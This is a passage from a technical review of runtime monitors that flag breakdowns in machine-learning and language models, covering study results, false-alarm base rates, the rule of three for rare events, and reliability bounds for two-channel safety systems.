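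The researchers should choose the alarm threshold using one set of faults and questions, then test it unchanged on new questions and new kinds of fault. Good results on familiar data may not carry over, as with Gorbett and colleagues' false-agreement detector. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that internal signs of instability depend on the model and the task. An operator would therefore need to repeat at least part of the test after changing either.

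The main result should be the alarm rate in each state, since a single overall score could hide a failure in one of them. Researchers who also test a response to the alarm, such as a restart, need to try the same response when no alarm has sounded. This control is still missing for the stress alarm in simulated cars.

Evaluations should also compare uncertainty signals with more direct checks. *LM-Fix* reports that checking directly for corrupted weights detects nearly all faults of more than two flipped bits. An uncertainty signal is more likely to be useful for faults that leave the weights intact.

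### Studies that come close

No study found so far measures alarm rates in all four states with thresholds fixed in advance, but three include some of what such a test needs.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. One monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. Another rejected detections whose features inside the network were unlike those of correct detections in training. The test set had 2,212 ordinary simulated images and corrupted versions of each. The table gives results for the ordinary images and for three corruptions at their highest strength, with each monitor's correct and incorrect rejections added together.

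| Images | Network was wrong | Image monitor rejected | Internal monitor rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2% | 19.1% | 10.6% |
| Fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 17.0% |
| Defocus blur | 61.6% | 100% | 28.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 81.6% | 100% | 13.2% |

Gaussian noise quadrupled the network's error rate but barely changed how often the internal monitor raised an alarm. The total variation between ordinary and very noisy images, which for a yes-or-no alarm is the difference between the two alarm rates, is 0.026 for the internal monitor and 0.809 for the image monitor. If the two kinds of image were equally common, guessing which kind an image was from whether the monitor raised an alarm would be wrong at least 49% of the time with the internal monitor and at least 10% with the image monitor.

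The image monitor also separated the noisy images from the network's ordinary errors, rejecting all of the noisy images but only about 20% of the ordinary images that the network got wrong. Whether its alarms in fog were correct depends on the monitor's purpose. The network was still right about most foggy images, so many of these alarms were false if the monitor was meant to catch errors, but they were correct if it was meant to detect a wholesale change in the inputs.

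Dario and colleagues point out that an anomaly inside the network may come from an unusual image or from the network processing a normal one incorrectly, and that we cannot tell which from the anomaly alone. Their experiment comes close to the test described above, but it did not separate confident errors from ignorance, and they induced faults only in the images.

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) used simulator recordings in which a car left the road, either because its driving network was faulty or because a working network met weather it had not been trained on. They set alarm thresholds from normal driving in sunshine, but chose the best of five strictness levels after seeing the results.

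An ensemble of ten networks warned of 95% of the failures caused by faulty models and 100% of those in extreme weather, averaged over warning times of one to three seconds. Grewal and colleagues wanted an alarm that worked whatever the cause, and this result met that aim. But the alarm alone would not help an operator choose between replacing the network and waiting for the weather to improve.

SelfOracle, a comparison monitor that uses only the camera images, caught 95% of the failures in extreme weather but only 57% of those from faulty models. If the ensemble raised an alarm and SelfOracle did not, that would therefore suggest a faulty model. This conclusion would be right about 90% of the time if the two causes were equally common and the two monitors missed failures independently. This is a rough estimate for one simulator, but it shows how two monitors with different weaknesses could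 help identify a cause that neither identifies alone.

The experiment does not show that a damaged network's own uncertainty would rise. Grewal and colleagues trained the ensemble's members separately and kept only those that could drive several laps without trouble, so the uncertainty appears to come from healthy networks processing the faulty car's inputs, such as a view from the edge of the road. The faults also represented inadequate training, which is closer to ignorance than to a breakdown.

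*TrainSDC* (2026) has the best procedure for setting a threshold. It chose the threshold on clean runs, then injected faults into two small language models during training. In separate clean runs, the alarm went off once in 1,628 steps. It caught 71% of the injected faults in Llama 3.2-1B and 63% in Qwen3-0.6B, but only 43% and 41% when a fault changed ten numbers. The experiment had no confident errors to compare with the faults, so it shows only how well the alarm separates faulty training steps from clean ones.

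### How many alarms would mark a breakdown?

A monitor that does well in such a test could still produce mostly irrelevant alarms if breakdowns are rare. Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs, and a test found the alarm rates in the table.

| State | Outputs | Alarm rate | Alarms | Outputs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| Confident error | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 1,900 |
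| Ignorance | 5,000 | 80% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct output | 92,900 | 1% | 929 | 91,971 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 5,119 | 94,881 |

Only 90 of the 5,119 alarms, or 1.8%, mark the breakdown. Most of the others come from ignorance, so eliminating false alarms on correct outputs would raise that share only to 2.1%. The monitor also fails to flag 1,900 of the 2,000 confident errors.

The same monitor looks quite good at detecting wrong outputs. About 82% of its alarms occur on wrong outputs, and its AUROC for separating wrong outputs from right ones is 0.79. An operator could reasonably use it to choose answers for review, but if every alarm shut the system down, more than 98% of the shutdowns would be mistaken.

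Grouping outputs, for example by server and hour, could make the monitor much better at finding breakdowns. If all 100 broken outputs came from one server in one hour, that server would have 90 alarms where about five would be normal. If they were scattered across the whole service, the total would be only about 85 alarms higher than usual, and a slightly harder mix of questions could cause the same increase.

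### How many breakdowns does the test need?

The 90% alarm rate in this example is an assumption. In practice, an operator has to estimate it from a limited number of breakdowns, and a perfect record in a small test is weak evidence.

Suppose a monitor misses a share p of breakdowns. The chance that it misses none of n independent breakdowns is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

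(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if none of n patients has a complication, a surgeon can be 95% confident that the risk is at most about 3/n. The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996), rounded. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

| Highest miss rate, with 95% confidence | Breakdowns needed, with no misses |
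|---|---|
| 10% | about 30 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |

A single miss weakens the result. For one event in n trials, *First time seeing a rare event* (Cook, 2023) gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.1/n to 4.7/n for the true rate. One miss in 3,000 breakdowns is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to 0.16%, and lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would require about 4,700 breakdowns with only one miss. The same interval applies to false alarms, so the one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps in *TrainSDC* is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.29%, if the steps can be treated as independent.

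If a monitor misses no faults in n trials, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 3/n on its miss rate. *Statistics for Business*, a textbook by Robert Stine and Dean Foster, states that the rule requires independent trials with a constant probability. Independence is hard to achieve. If researchers inject 30 faults and collect 100 outputs from each, they have 3,000 outputs but may have only 30 independent trials, because a monitor that detects a fault in one output will often detect it in the next. The bound would then be about 10%, not 0.1%. The probability of a miss may also change when the developer updates the model.

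Operators are unlikely to have records of 3,000 real breakdowns, so they would have to rely mainly on injected faults. The bound would then apply only to faults like the injected ones, and a monitor that caught all 3,000 injected bit flips could still miss every routing error.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds of this kind makes the result more pessimistic than the nominal 5% level suggests. If an operator multiplies a cautious bound on the frequency of breakdowns by a cautious bound on the miss rate, the product is no longer a 95% bound on missed breakdowns.

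### Multiplying the system's reliability by the monitor's

Suppose a system breaks down on one day in 1,000 and its monitor misses one breakdown in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates to predict a missed breakdown on one day in a million is valid only if the miss rate applies to the breakdowns the system actually has. A miss rate measured on other faults could be far too low, because the conditions that break the system may also disable the monitor.

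Engineers face the same problem with safety systems that have two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that separately developed programs tend to fail together because some situations are harder than others. Suppose 10% of situations are hard, and each channel fails in 1% of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each channel then fails in one situation in 1,000. But both fail in 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 of situations, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the simple product. In general:

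chance that both fail = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the channels' overall failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B are their chances of failure in a particular situation. The covariance is positive when the same situations are hard for both. As in the formula for false agreement between language models, the second term adds the failures that the channels share and is difficult to estimate.

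Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by making one channel simple enough to be "possibly perfect", where "perfect" means that it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. The idea came from work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The backup was a much simpler hard-wired system.

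For the simple channel, p_B now stands for the probability that it is imperfect, not for its failure rate. If it is perfect, the two channels never fail together. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever the main channel does. Since imperfection is a fixed property of the channel, it does not become more likely in hard situations. This gives:

chance that both fail ≤ p_A × p_B

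Assessors don't know these two probabilities exactly, and their beliefs about them may be linked. If the main channel fails a test because its designers misunderstood what it had to do, the simple channel may suffer from the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that a common fault affects both:

chance that both fail ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates when there is no common fault. With C at 1 in 100,000, P_A at 1 in 1,000 and P_B at 1 in 100, the bound is about 1 in 50,000. Improving both channels to 1 in 10,000 reduces the product of P_A and P_B to 1 in 100 million, but the bound remains about 1 in 100,000 because C has not changed.

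They adapt the argument to a system with a monitor by replacing p_A with the system's failure rate and C with the rate of failures in anything the system and monitor share, such as a sensor. For a language model and its monitor, the shared parts could include the serving software and the input.

### Objections to the "possibly perfect" channel

The main practical difficulty is estimating the probability of imperfection. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody had experience of doing this, and the number C has to cover both real common faults and any link between the assessors' beliefs. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, add that failure-free tests may not help. A long run without failures could mean that a channel is perfect or that its failures are extremely rare. Under the most cautious assumptions, even infinitely many successful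 tests would not increase confidence in perfection.

They propose replacing perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure rate below some very small value ε. For a nuclear protection channel that has to act about 100 times in its life, an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99% chance of no failures. If p_B is now the chance that the channel is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

chance that both fail ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

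This is easier to support with tests, but it gives a weaker bound. With p_A at 1 in 1,000, p_B at 1 in 100 and ε at 1 in 10,000, the bound is about 1 in 9,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 for the simple product.

A more basic objection to an uncertainty monitor is that the property it checks may be a poor sign of breakdown, even if its code is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A300 flight in 1997 on which a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast. The monitor, working exactly as specified, triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

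How well a property indicates the event of interest varies from case to case, so Littlewood and Rushby argue that engineers should measure it as a reliability rather than count it toward the monitor's perfection. A program that compares stored weights with a reference copy might be simple enough to support a claim of possible perfection, at least in detecting changes to those weights. A program that raises an alarm when entropy exceeds 1 nat could be just as simple and free of bugs, but it would still raise no alarm for a broken model that answers every question with exclamation marks.
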